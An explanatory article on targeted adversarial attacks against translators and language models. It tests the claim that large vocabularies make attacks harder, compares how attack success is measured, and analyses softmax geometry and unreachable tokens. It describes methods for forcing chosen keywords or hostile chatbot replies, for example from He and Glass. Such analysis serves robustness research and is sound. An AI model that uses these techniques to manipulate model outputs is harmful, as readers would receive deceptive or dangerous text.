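# Targeted adversarial attacks on sequence generation models and the effect of vocabulary size

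## Targeted attacks, vocabularies and the original claim

A targeted adversarial attack is a change to the input of a machine learning model, usually a small one, that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. Much of the research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which put each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, for example, and an image recognizer might have a thousand. A sequence generation model, such as a translator, chatbot or image captioner, instead builds its output piece by piece, selecting each piece from a vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) argued that the size of this vocabulary makes targeted attacks harder on translators than on classifiers. Other researchers have repeated the argument, but whether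 it holds depends a good deal on how one measures difficulty.

### How a model writes a sentence

The pieces are called tokens, and they can be words, word fragments or single characters, depending on the model. A model's output vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use in its output, and V is the size of that set. The translators that Ebrahimi and his co-authors attacked read their input character by character but wrote whole English words, from vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000. Language models have vocabularies of similar size. The first LLaMA models, from Meta, have 32,000 tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

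A translator of this kind has two parts. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, working from those vectors and from the tokens it has already written. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the V logits into V probabilities that add up to one:

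$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token i and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose a decoder has written "He is a" and its vocabulary has only four words:

| Word | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 4 | 0.704 | 1 |
| nurse | 3 | 0.259 | 2 |
| teacher | 1 | 0.035 | 3 |
| lemon | −2 | 0.002 | 4 |

The decoder selects a word, appends it to the sentence and computes new logits for the next position. The loop ends when the decoder selects a token that marks the end of the text. A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, typically runs the same loop without a separate encoder, taking a piece of text as input and generating a continuation.

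There are several ways to select the word. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, which is "doctor" here, but this can miss the most probable sentence. If one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, the pair has probability 0.18, while an opening word with probability 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9 give 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial sentences at once and keeping those with the highest total log-probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for translation and summarization, where there is more or less one correct output. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), designers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search. These systems commonly draw each token at random in proportion to its (often adjusted) probability.

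The attacker's task depends somewhat on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the target word has to rank first at one step. With beam search, a whole sentence containing the word has to outscore the alternatives, and with random sampling, even a good attack succeeds only some of the time. In every case, each step is a choice among V candidates, so researchers can treat a text generator as a classifier that runs repeatedly.

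### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two main versions for classifiers. C(x) is the class a model assigns to input x, and C\*(x) is the correct class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class and looks for an input x′ close to x such that C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker first picks a wrong class t and then looks for an x′ close to x such that C(x′) = t.

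With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. If a malware detector can only answer "malicious" or "benign", the only wrong answer for a malicious file is "benign", so an attacker who wants any wrong answer is aiming for that one. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) note the same thing about binary classifiers in general in *Seq2Sick*, a study of attacks on translation and summarization.

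With three or more classes, a targeted attack can be harder than an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner observe that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. If turning a picture of a cat into "dog" takes a change of size 1 and turning it into "truck" takes a change of size 4, an untargeted attack succeeds with a change of size 1, which isn't enough for an attacker who needs "truck". Carlini and Wagner therefore report three figures for targeted attacks: the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random. A study that reports only the easiest class gives little evidence of whether attackers can get the output they want.

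The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" apply somewhat loosely to translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues recall a case in which Facebook's translator accidentally rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. They note that "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but far less harmful. Either mistranslation would satisfy an untargeted attacker, but an attacker targeting the word "attack" would need that word to appear. They also define an intermediate "controlled" attack, which removes a particular word from the translation without specifying its replacement.

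Targeted attacks on text come in two main forms. A keyword attack requires one or more given words to appear somewhere in the output, and an exact-match attack requires the output to match a given string token for token.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the input would raise or lower the target word's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and uses "gray-box" for the many cases in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, but it better shows the worst an attacker could do.

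Researchers often measure how far a translation has moved with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences it shares with a reference text. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the English sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order" should be translated into German as "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten", but an attacker wants "verhaftet" (arrests) in place of "hilft" (helps). If that is the only change, the new translation shares 8 of its 9 words with the reference, along with 6 of its 8 word pairs, 5 of its 7 triples and 4 of its 6 runs of four. BLEU in its usual form is the geometric mean of those four shares, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Here it is about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still fairly high even though the policeman now arrests the protesters instead of helping them.

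### The claim

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue briefly that a targeted attack is relatively simple when a classifier has few classes. The attacker alters the input until it crosses a decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model puts in different classes. A translator has a vocabulary of at least tens of thousands of words, so they consider an attacker less likely to succeed "for most possible target words".

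The claim concerns typical targets, so it allows for some words being easy to force. A model with a large vocabulary still has decision boundaries, and a translation model crosses one when its output switches from "doctor" to "nurse". A targeted attack depends on whether the boundary of the attacker's chosen word is close enough for the attack to reach. The paper gave the argument as a reason for choosing targets by likelihood, and its experiment varied that likelihood rather than the size of the vocabulary. Later writers have sometimes relied on the argument as if it were more than a plausible motivation for the research design.

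Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) make a closely related argument about image captioning in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. They write that a targeted attack on a classifier usually becomes harder as the number of labels grows. If each possible caption counts as a label, the attacker must hit one label among "an almost infinite number", which corresponds to almost no volume in the search space. Cheng and colleagues make the same argument for translation and summarization, as part of a wider case that such models are more robust than image classifiers. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) returns to the version about words, arguing that a successful attack is harder to find because a translator classifies each token into one of at least tens of thousands of classes.

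These are two different arguments. One counts the words available at a single step, and the other counts whole sentences.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Vocabulary size is the simplest of them. It can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one item. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) uses this measure, under which one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits. Ten classes come to 3.3 bits, 1,000 classes to 10 bits, and 50,000 tokens to 15.6 bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 50 times as large as a set of 1,000 image classes, but specifying one item from it takes only about 1.6 times as many bits. Image datasets can also have many classes, and one version of ImageNet has 21,000, or about 14 bits.

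The number of possible outputs depends on text length as well as vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a text of t tokens can take V^t forms, so ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow roughly 10⁴⁷ texts, or 156 bits. This is the "almost infinite" number in the captioning argument. Length affects it more than vocabulary size does, because doubling V adds only one bit per token, while doubling t doubles the total number of bits. If an attacker wants to dictate a ten-class classifier's answers to five pictures in a row, there are 100,000 possible outputs, more than the number of words in any of the 2018 vocabularies.

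Attacks also differ in how many outputs would satisfy the attacker. An exact-match attack succeeds with only one text out of V^t. A keyword attack succeeds with any text that contains the word, which is about one in 5,000 ten-token texts, or 12.3 bits, compared with 156 for the exact match. Requiring a second keyword raises the figure to about 25 bits. These counts assume that all strings of tokens are equally easy to produce, which is not true of any real model because most of the strings are gibberish, so they are at best a rough guide to difficulty. They do show that one cannot infer the difficulty of a keyword attack from the number of possible sentences. Chen and colleagues make the related point that captions expressing the same thing in different words should not count as different classes.

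The last quantity is the target's rank in the model's ordering of candidates before the attack. In the table above, "nurse" has rank 2 and "lemon" has rank 4. To replace "doctor", an attacker has to close a gap of one logit point for "nurse" and six for "lemon". If we add 49,996 words to this vocabulary, each with a logit of −20, V grows from 4 to 50,000, but the gap for "nurse" is still one point. However, an attacker who picks a target at random will almost certainly draw one of the new words, which start 24 points behind "doctor".

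When targets are chosen at random, their average rank rises with vocabulary size. A wrong class drawn at random from ten has an average rank of 6, and a wrong word drawn at random from 50,000 has an average rank of about 25,000. "Most possible target words" are therefore words to which the model gave a very low probability before the attack, and a low success rate on them could reflect that low probability as much as the number of words. Rank is a crude measure, since the second-ranked word may be almost as probable as the first or far less probable. Surprisal, minus the base-2 logarithm of the word's probability, captures more. In the four-word example, it is 1.9 bits for "nurse" and 9.2 for "lemon". It equals log₂ V for every token only when the model gives all tokens equal probability.

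A keyword attack can also place the target word at any of many positions in the output. The word may rank 3,000th at the start of a sentence and 5th near the end. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore aim, in each round of their search, for the position where the target's logit is closest to the leading token's.

The cleanest test of the 2018 claim would compare models that differ only in vocabulary size, using equally likely targets and outputs of equal length. Other evidence tests parts of the claim. Geometry can predict how the regions for different words fit together, and experiments on classifiers can change the number of classes while keeping the output a single label. In translation, researchers can hold the vocabulary fixed and vary either the likelihood of the target or the number of words it requires. With language models, they can measure how much more control over the input an attacker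 needs for each extra output token. Comparing image classifiers with translators gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the inputs also differ. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word. Speech recognizers and image captioners are useful here because they produce text but take sound or images as input. Tests on deployed translators address the more practical question of how effective an attack remains when the attacker cannot see inside the model.

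## How success is measured when the output is a sentence

Studies of targeted attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack met a stated rule for success. The rule is simple for classifiers. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so if the model's label changes, the model has made a mistake. Translation models and chatbots output text rather than a label, so researchers have used a variety of other rules, and the same output often counts as a success under one rule and a failure under another.

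### Why a changed output isn't enough

Most sentences have several correct translations, so an output can change without becoming wrong. It can also change in ways that hardly matter. Cheng and colleagues left the plain untargeted attack out of their study because replacing a single word, even "the" or "a", counts as success, and their method could easily reach a 100% success rate.

The correct output also depends on the input, which the attacker has altered. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, discuss an attack by Cheng and colleagues that aimed to force the German words for "dog" and "sits" into a translation. The attack changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" into a sentence beginning "A dog is sit with another", and the model produced a German sentence about a sitting dog. The translation contained the target keywords, but the model made no error,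 because the altered input did describe a sitting dog. An input is an invalid example when the new output is a correct response to the alteration. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, found that 25% to 68% of the successes of the attacks they checked were invalid examples.

### Rules about particular words

Suppose a translator produces the eight-word sentence "Doctors say this new drug is completely safe", and an attacker wants the word "deadly" in it. Three different attacks on the source sentence might lead to these outputs:

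- Swap: "Doctors say this new drug is completely deadly"
- Garble: "Deadly doctors say this new drug of of"
- Paraphrase: "Physicians call the latest medicine entirely without risk"

The loosest targeted rule counts an attack as successful if the keyword appears anywhere in the output, so the swap and the garble both pass. When there are several keywords, Cheng and colleagues require all of them to appear, in any order. If the attacker wants both "completely" and "deadly", only the swap passes.

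Cheng and colleagues also use a rule without keywords, which they call the non-overlapping attack. They describe it as requiring the new output to share no words with the original, but their formula requires only that the word at each position differ from the original word at that position. The garble repeats five words of the original, each moved one place to the right, so it satisfies the formula but not the description. The paraphrase satisfies both, although it's a good translation. Henderson and colleagues make the same objection about summaries, where a model can be right with no overlap at all.

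If the target is the text of the swap and only an exact match counts, the other two outputs fail. Researchers can also give partial credit for the share of the target's tokens that the model produces, then report the average share or set a threshold, such as the 50% success level in Fort's scaling fits. The garble contains six of the eight target words, but none in the right place, so its share is 75% if position is ignored and zero if it counts.

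Wu and colleagues propose a stricter rule to exclude invalid examples. They pick a word in the source sentence that the attacker may not change. The attack succeeds if the output contains none of the translations that a bilingual dictionary lists for that word. The altered sentence must also remain fluent, because a word in a meaningless sentence may have no correct translation. This rule handles the sitting dog example, but the attacker no longer chooses what replaces the missing word, so the attack can't directly test whether a large vocabulary makes a chosen word hard to force into the output. Wu and colleagues call the attack targeted, though it is closer to what Ebrahimi and colleagues call a controlled attack.

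### Keeping the rest of the sentence

A keyword rule gives the swap and the garble equal credit, even though only the swap would deceive a reader. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare the attacked translation with an ideal one. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the attacked translation, and T_p the original with only the target word replaced. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

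for a threshold α that the researcher sets. For a controlled attack, T_p has a placeholder for an unknown word where the removed word stood.

The division corrects for the fact that even a perfect attack lowers BLEU, by an amount that depends on the position of the replaced word. In the swap, which is identical to T_p, the new word comes last. The swapped sentence shares 7 of 8 words with the original, 6 of 7 word pairs, 5 of 6 three-word sequences and 4 of 5 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 0.84. Replacing the fourth word instead would leave fewer matching sequences and give a BLEU of 0.50. After the division, both attacks score 1.

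The garbled output has a BLEU of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.61, so it counts as a success at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.7. Raising α can only lower the success rate, and the first attacks it excludes are those that damage the sentence most. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the success rate against α instead of choosing one value. In one of their examples, an attack that changed "a safe feminist" to "a safe ruin" and left everything else alone has a ratio of 1.00. Another attack, which replaced "competition" with "throwaway planet" and slightly disturbed the words around it, has a ratio of 0.70.

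The printed formula doesn't check that the target word appears in the translation. A failed attack that left the translation unchanged would have a ratio of 1/0.84, or 1.19, and pass at any sensible α. Ebrahimi and colleagues presumably apply the rule only after confirming that the word has appeared, but anyone reusing the formula has to add that check.

Studies of untargeted attacks instead count a drop in BLEU as success. In *TransFool* (2023), an attack succeeds if the new translation's BLEU score is less than half that of the original translation. In the example, if the reference is identical to the original translation, the harmless paraphrase counts as a successful attack because its BLEU score is zero, while the garbled translation narrowly fails.

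### Asking a classifier what the translation means

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, use a classifier to label the translations. Their attack, ACT, succeeds if the classifier puts the new translation in a different class from the original translation, for instance negative instead of positive. The altered source sentence is supposed to keep its original meaning and class.

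An attack can fool the classifier while leaving the translation correct. To guard against this, ACT keeps searching until the BLEU score between the old and new translations falls below 0.4 and the new class leads the correct one by more than 2 logit points. A second classifier, not used in the search, then determines whether the attack succeeded. On English-to-French translations of film reviews, the success rate was 28% when the attack stopped as soon as the first classifier's prediction changed, and 40% when it had to meet both stopping conditions. The stricter rule probably helped because many attacks that stopped earlier had exploited quirks of the first classifier.

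These safeguards don't fully solve the problem. French speakers judged the sentiment of 80 translations counted as successes, and the paper reports 71.3% agreement as evidence that most of them really had changed sentiment. The wording is unclear, since the paper describes the figure as agreement with the dataset's own labels, which would suggest the opposite. Even on the favorable reading, more than a quarter of the counted successes were the classifier's mistakes. The BLEU condition also excludes some of the most harmful errors. The swap reverses the meaning of the sentence, but its BLEU score against the original is 0.84, far too high for ACT to stop there.

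ACT's success rate fell to 23% on news articles with four topics, and the paper suggests that more classes make the attack harder. This is weak evidence for the claim about vocabulary size. Any change of class counts as a success for ACT, so extra classes give it more ways to succeed. Also, a few altered words can probably change the tone of a film review more easily than the topic of a news report.

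### Weighing the damage against the change

Most studies report other measures alongside the success rate. The relative decrease in BLEU is the fall in the score divided by the score before the attack, so a drop from 40 to 30 is a decrease of 0.25. Source similarity estimates how much of the input's meaning survived, often by turning the original and altered sentences into vectors and comparing their directions. The number of edits measures how much the attacker had to change, and the number of queries to the model measures how much work the search took.

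Researchers don't always agree on whether a larger drop in BLEU is better or worse. Sadrizadeh and colleagues count it as a better result for their keyword attack, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule penalizes it. In the example, the garble lowers BLEU by 48% and the swap by 16%, so the outputs would rank in opposite orders under the two criteria.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, combine damage and source similarity in one score. They start from a simple requirement: an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let x be the source sentence and x̂ its altered version, y a reference translation, and y_M and ŷ_M the model's translations before and after the attack. If s is a similarity score between 0 and 1, the damage d and the total score S are

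$$d = 1 - \frac{s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}, \qquad S = s(x, \hat{x}) + d$$

where the damage is zero if the new translation is no worse than the old one. An attack counts as a success if S is greater than 1, which means that the translation lost a larger share of its quality than the source lost of its similarity.

To choose a similarity score, Michel and colleagues had people rate the similarity of sentence pairs on a six-point scale and compared the ratings with three automatic scores. For French, the correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for BLEU, 0.44 for METEOR, which recognizes synonyms, and 0.59 for chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words. For English, the correlations were 0.36, 0.48 and 0.50. None of these is high, but chrF did best in both languages and became their main measure.

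They then attacked translators from French, German and Czech into English by changing three words per sentence, in three ways. One attack could use any replacement words, another only words with similar vectors, and a third only swapped letters inside words. These were the average scores for a French-to-English model that works with whole words:

| Attack | Source similarity | Damage | S |
|---|---|---|---|
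| Any replacement | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Similar words | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Swapped letters | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

The unrestricted attack does the most damage, but it changes the source just as much, and its S is slightly below 1 before rounding. Only the letter-swapping attack had an S consistently above 1 across all the models and languages. This is partly because swapping letters lowers chrF only a little, since most runs of characters survive. Under METEOR, the similar-word attack had higher source similarity than letter swapping for Czech and German.

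The threshold can also count trivial attacks as successes. An unchanged sentence scores exactly 1, so a tiny alteration succeeds if the damage it causes is even slightly larger. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the score, and giving S alone only where a single number is necessary. Their experiments are untargeted, but they note that the framework could cover keyword attacks. The damage score would then depend on whether the keyword appears in the translation, and the source score on whether the attacker had simply written the keyword's equivalent into the input.

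Henderson and colleagues divide the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs, rather than adding terms as Michel and colleagues do. They call this ratio the adversarial gain. If both methods used the same distances, the gain would exceed 1 exactly when S does. However, Henderson and colleagues don't use 1 as the threshold. They estimate the typical gain between pairs of ordinary sentences and look for attacks whose gain is well above it. For summarization, the ordinary gain averaged about 2.2, and the gain of Cheng and colleagues' attack averaged about 135. The average of 135 is hard to interpret, because the ratio becomes very large when the measured input distance is close to zero. For example, replacing "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a news sentence registered as almost no change and produced a gain of nearly 4,700.

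Another option is to compare source and translation similarity across a range of attack strengths instead of reporting a single number. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) do this in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, plotting one similarity against the other. For most attacks the two fall together, which they take as evidence that translation models are fairly robust. Their results also depend on the similarity measure. Under BLEU, an attack that imitates typing errors, at its best setting, lowered the similarity of the translations by 0.20 more than that of the sources. Under BertScore, which compares vectors from a language model, the difference was −0.01, so the attack did no extra damage to the translations.

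### One sentence under every rule

The table below applies these rules to the three outputs. It uses the original translation as the reference, BLEU as the similarity score for translations, and an assumed source similarity of 0.8 in each case.

| Rule | Swap | Garble | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deadly" present | yes | yes | no |
| "completely" and "deadly" present | yes | no | no |
| No word kept in its position | no | yes | yes |
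| No word shared with the original | no | no | yes |
| Exact match with the swap's text | yes | no | no |
| Share of that text's words, in position | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| BLEU ratio at least 0.5 | yes (1.00) | yes (0.61) | no (0) |
| BLEU less than half the original's | no (0.84) | no (0.52) | yes (0) |
| Sentiment class changed | yes | depends on the classifier | no |
| S greater than 1 | no (0.96) | yes (1.28) | yes (1.80) |

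The swap, the only output that would mislead a patient, fails every rule that rewards a large overall change. The paraphrase does well on the same rules because BLEU doesn't count synonyms as matches. Human raters would see no damage in it, and its S would fall to 0.8. The rules that specify a word or string are the relevant ones for studying vocabulary size, ideally with a check that the rest of the sentence was preserved and that the attacker didn't put the target in the source.

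### Choices outside the rule

Two studies can use the same rule for success and still report rates that aren't comparable if they divide by different totals. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide by all the sentences in the test set. Wu and colleagues count only words that the model translated correctly before the attack, up to three per sentence. Suppose an attack targets one word in each of 1,000 sentences. If the model already mistranslates 200 of those words and the attack succeeds on 400 of the rest, its success rate is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second.

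The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts an attack gets. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' keyword attack starts with a strict penalty on changing the sentence's meaning and, if that fails, tries again with a looser one. Wu and colleagues' method draws up to 100 candidate sentences per input. Both attacks count as successful on an input if any attempt works.

Secondary measures, such as similarity to the original or number of queries, can cover all inputs or only successful attacks. Sadrizadeh and colleagues average similarity and BLEU over successful keyword attacks only, so an attack that fails on hard sentences may seem to alter its inputs less than one that succeeds on them. For their controlled attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues count character changes over successes but queries over all attempts. *TransFool* reports both versions for its main comparison. Its own attack had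 similar results either way, but the successful examples from two rival attacks, one adapted from Cheng and colleagues, were neither fluent nor close in meaning to the originals.

Decoding has perhaps the largest effect. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, looked for inputs that would make chatbots produce any of 1,000 hostile sentences, such as "shut up". The inputs didn't have to resemble real ones, so this is a more permissive setting than most. They define several kinds of "hit":

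- A greedy hit is an exact match under greedy decoding.
- A sample-average hit requires the target's average log-probability per word to exceed a threshold, which they set to the model's average on real replies.
- A sample-minimum hit requires every word of the target to exceed that threshold, so common words can't make up for an improbable insult.

Each sampling rule also has a version in which the input must be plausible under a language model. In their stronger model trained on technical support chats, the search found no greedy hits for the hostile sentences, but it found sample-minimum hits for 17% of them and sample-average hits for 58%. These rates fell to 10% and 49% when the input had to be plausible. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), a follow-up on preventing such replies, focuses on sampling because of these results.

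A sampling hit does not mean the model is likely to produce the target sentence. The threshold in this model corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 51 per word, so a target of four words and an end marker can qualify with a chance of roughly 1 in 340 million per draw. An attacker who needs that exact sentence would wait a long time. He and Glass's point is that a typical real reply of that length is equally improbable, so the insult is no less likely than a normal answer.

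The choice of targets makes a similar difference. On the same model, He and Glass got greedy hits for 83% of targets that the model had already given as replies to other inputs, but no hits of any kind for random strings of common words. Both sets of targets use the same 30,000-word vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain the gap.

The position of the target word also affects the success rate. Sadrizadeh and colleagues, whose search picks the easiest position, report that their success rate drops sharply if they fix the position in advance. This makes studies harder to compare even when their targets appear equally likely. Ebrahimi and colleagues and Sadrizadeh and colleagues both describe attacks that target the second-most likely word. Ebrahimi and colleagues do so at a given position, whereas Sadrizadeh and colleagues choose the position where that word is closest in likelihood to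 the most likely one, so their attack has a smaller difference to overcome.

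## Theory: what the geometry of word choice predicts

Before choosing each word, a text generator's decoder condenses the input and the words it has already written into one vector, the hidden state h, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. The output layer then turns h into logits. Because this layer is linear, one can calculate exactly how far h has to move before the model picks a different word, and how that distance changes as the vocabulary grows.

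### Regions and boundaries

The output layer stores a vector $w_j$ and a number $b_j$, called a bias, for each word j. The word's logit is the dot product of $w_j$ and h plus the bias, $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$. With the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the V logits are z = Wh + b.

Word t beats word j when

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + (b_t - b_j) > 0$$

The states in which a word t scores higher than one particular other word fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs t only if t scores higher than every other word, so the decision region of t is the overlap of V − 1 half-spaces, where V is the vocabulary size.

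*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows a flat slice through these regions for Qwen-2, a small language model with half a billion parameters. The state after "The quick brown fox" lies in the region for "jumps", and the state after "https://" lies in the region for "www".

Suppose the model currently chooses word y. An untargeted attack can cross any of the boundaries around y's region, so the distance it needs is that of the nearest one:

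$$d_{\text{any}} = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}$$

A targeted attack has to make t beat every other word, so h must move at least as far as the hardest of those comparisons requires:

$$d_t \ge \max_{j \ne t} \frac{z_j - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_j \rVert}$$

This is only a lower bound, because a state at which t overtakes its hardest rival may still favor some other word.

Both formulas divide a difference in logits by the distance between two word vectors, so a target's rank alone doesn't determine how far away it is. In the earlier example, the words "doctor", "nurse", "teacher" and "lemon" have logits 4, 3, 1 and −2. If the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" are 0.5 apart, which is plausible for words with similar uses, the boundary between them is 1/0.5 = 2 units away. If the vectors for "doctor" and "lemon" are 4 apart, their boundary is 6/4 = 1.5 units away. The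 last-ranked word can therefore be closer than the second-ranked one, provided no third word has a higher logit at the point where "lemon" ties with "doctor".

The formulas also show that adding a word, with h and the rest of the layer fixed, can only shrink the distance for an untargeted attack or leave it the same, because there is one more boundary the attack can cross. The distance for a targeted attack can only grow or stay the same, because the target word must outscore one more word. These directions agree with the 2018 claim, but the size of the effect depends on where the word vectors lie.

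### A vocabulary on a circle

Suppose K word vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle and all biases are zero. If h equals one of the vectors, the model chooses that word. Each word's region is a wedge with its tip at the center of the circle, and the nearest boundary is sin(π/K) from h.

If a target's vector makes an angle φ with h, the near edge of its wedge is at an angle of φ − π/K from h. The distance from h to the wedge is the sine of that angle if it is less than 90°. Beyond 90° the distance is 1, because the nearest point of the wedge is its tip. In all the cases below, the lower bound equals the exact distance.

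| Number of words | Nearest error | Average over all targets | Target at 90° to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With 100 words, a tiny push causes some error, but the average target is about as far away as it was with four. The last column follows one word, which gets harder to reach as the vocabulary grows. With four words, h only has to pass the midpoint between its own vector and the target's, but with 100 it has to get past all the words in between. The average hardly changes because the larger vocabulary also contains many words close to h, which are easy targets.

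Without biases, the distance to any word that can win is also at most the length of h, however large the vocabulary is, because such a word wins at some states arbitrarily close to h = 0, where all logits are zero. A low bias can put a word beyond this limit. Many models also rescale h to a roughly constant length, so the attacker can't shrink it toward zero. If h has to stay on the circle, the attacker must rotate it instead, by an average of 90° with two words, 75° with four and 89° with 100. These averages don't rise steadily with vocabulary size either.

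Two dimensions exaggerate how crowded the words are. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, all the vectors can be at right angles to each other. Every target is then 0.71 away, and so is the nearest error, whether there are ten words or 10,000. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, but random vectors in a few hundred dimensions are still nearly at right angles. For random vectors of length 1 in 512 dimensions, the nearest error is about 0.67 away with 100 words and about 0.64 away with 30,000, while a typical target stays at about 0.71. In trained models, words with similar uses tend to cluster, so the nearest errors are probably closer than this.

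### Words that can never win

A word may have no region at all, because no h lies in all of its half-spaces. Without biases, this happens when the word's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all (a triangle, for three words in a plane). The word's vector is then a weighted average of the others, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the word never comes first, whatever h is. With biases, the word can win only if its bias is higher than the same weighted average of the other words' biases.

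Under greedy decoding, a targeted attack cannot make the model output such a word, whatever the input. This would be an extreme form of the difficulty that Ebrahimi and colleagues predicted, and it would get worse if larger vocabularies left more words inside the hull. With random sampling the word can still appear, but without bias terms its probability never exceeds 50%, because at least one other word is always at least as likely.

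Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that words inside the hull have this handicap and looked for such words in small language models. They worried about very predictable phrases that end in a comparatively rare word, such as "the United States of America". Rare words often have short vectors, which are more likely to be inside the hull, so a model might be unable to give "America" the high probability it should have in that phrase.

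Exact methods for finding the hull were too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method. In AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, this method classified 6,155 words as interior with a 50-dimensional h and 2,064 with a 200-dimensional one. They found the highest probability the model gave each word anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest of these peaks in each group. The average was 0.004% for interior words and 44.3% for the rest in the 50-dimensional model, and 0.113% and 99.0% in the 200-dimensional model. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it and has no word vectors, gave the same two sets of interior words average peaks of 20.7% and 12.5% respectively, so the words' rarity doesn't fully explain their low probabilities in AWD-LSTM.

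The number of interior words is much less certain. Demeter and colleagues set a parameter of their method to the lowest value that classified at least 1,000 words as interior, so the method was bound to find many. They had checked its accuracy against the exact hull only in ten or fewer dimensions. The method probably identified words that are hard for these models to produce, but it didn't show that the models can't rank them first.

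Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximation with an exact test that also takes biases into account. For a given word, they used linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to check whether any h with entries between −100 and 100 satisfies all the half-space conditions at once. Because this is slow for large vocabularies, they first tried a quicker search, which sets h to the word's own vector and, whenever another word scores higher, reflects h across the boundary between the two. They ran the exact test only on the words that this search couldn't resolve.

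Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable tokens in any of seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, all among the 32 from one developer, Helsinki-NLP. Most of these tokens were single characters or corrupted text. Only two were word stems, one of them a capitalized Russian form of "preliminary", and the models could write the same words with other tokens. The study tested only greedy decoding. In beam search, a token that never ranks first can still appear in the chosen sentence.

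Vocabulary size alone seems to be a poor guide to whether a model has unreachable words. Grivas and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 random word vectors, no words should be unreachable once h has more than about 30 dimensions. The models they tested had at least 256. In three Chinese-to-English translators that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, 8, 3 and 366 tokens needed the exact test. None of the three had unreachable tokens, but the arrangement of their vectors evidently varied a great deal. Rare tokens were generally the hardest to verify.

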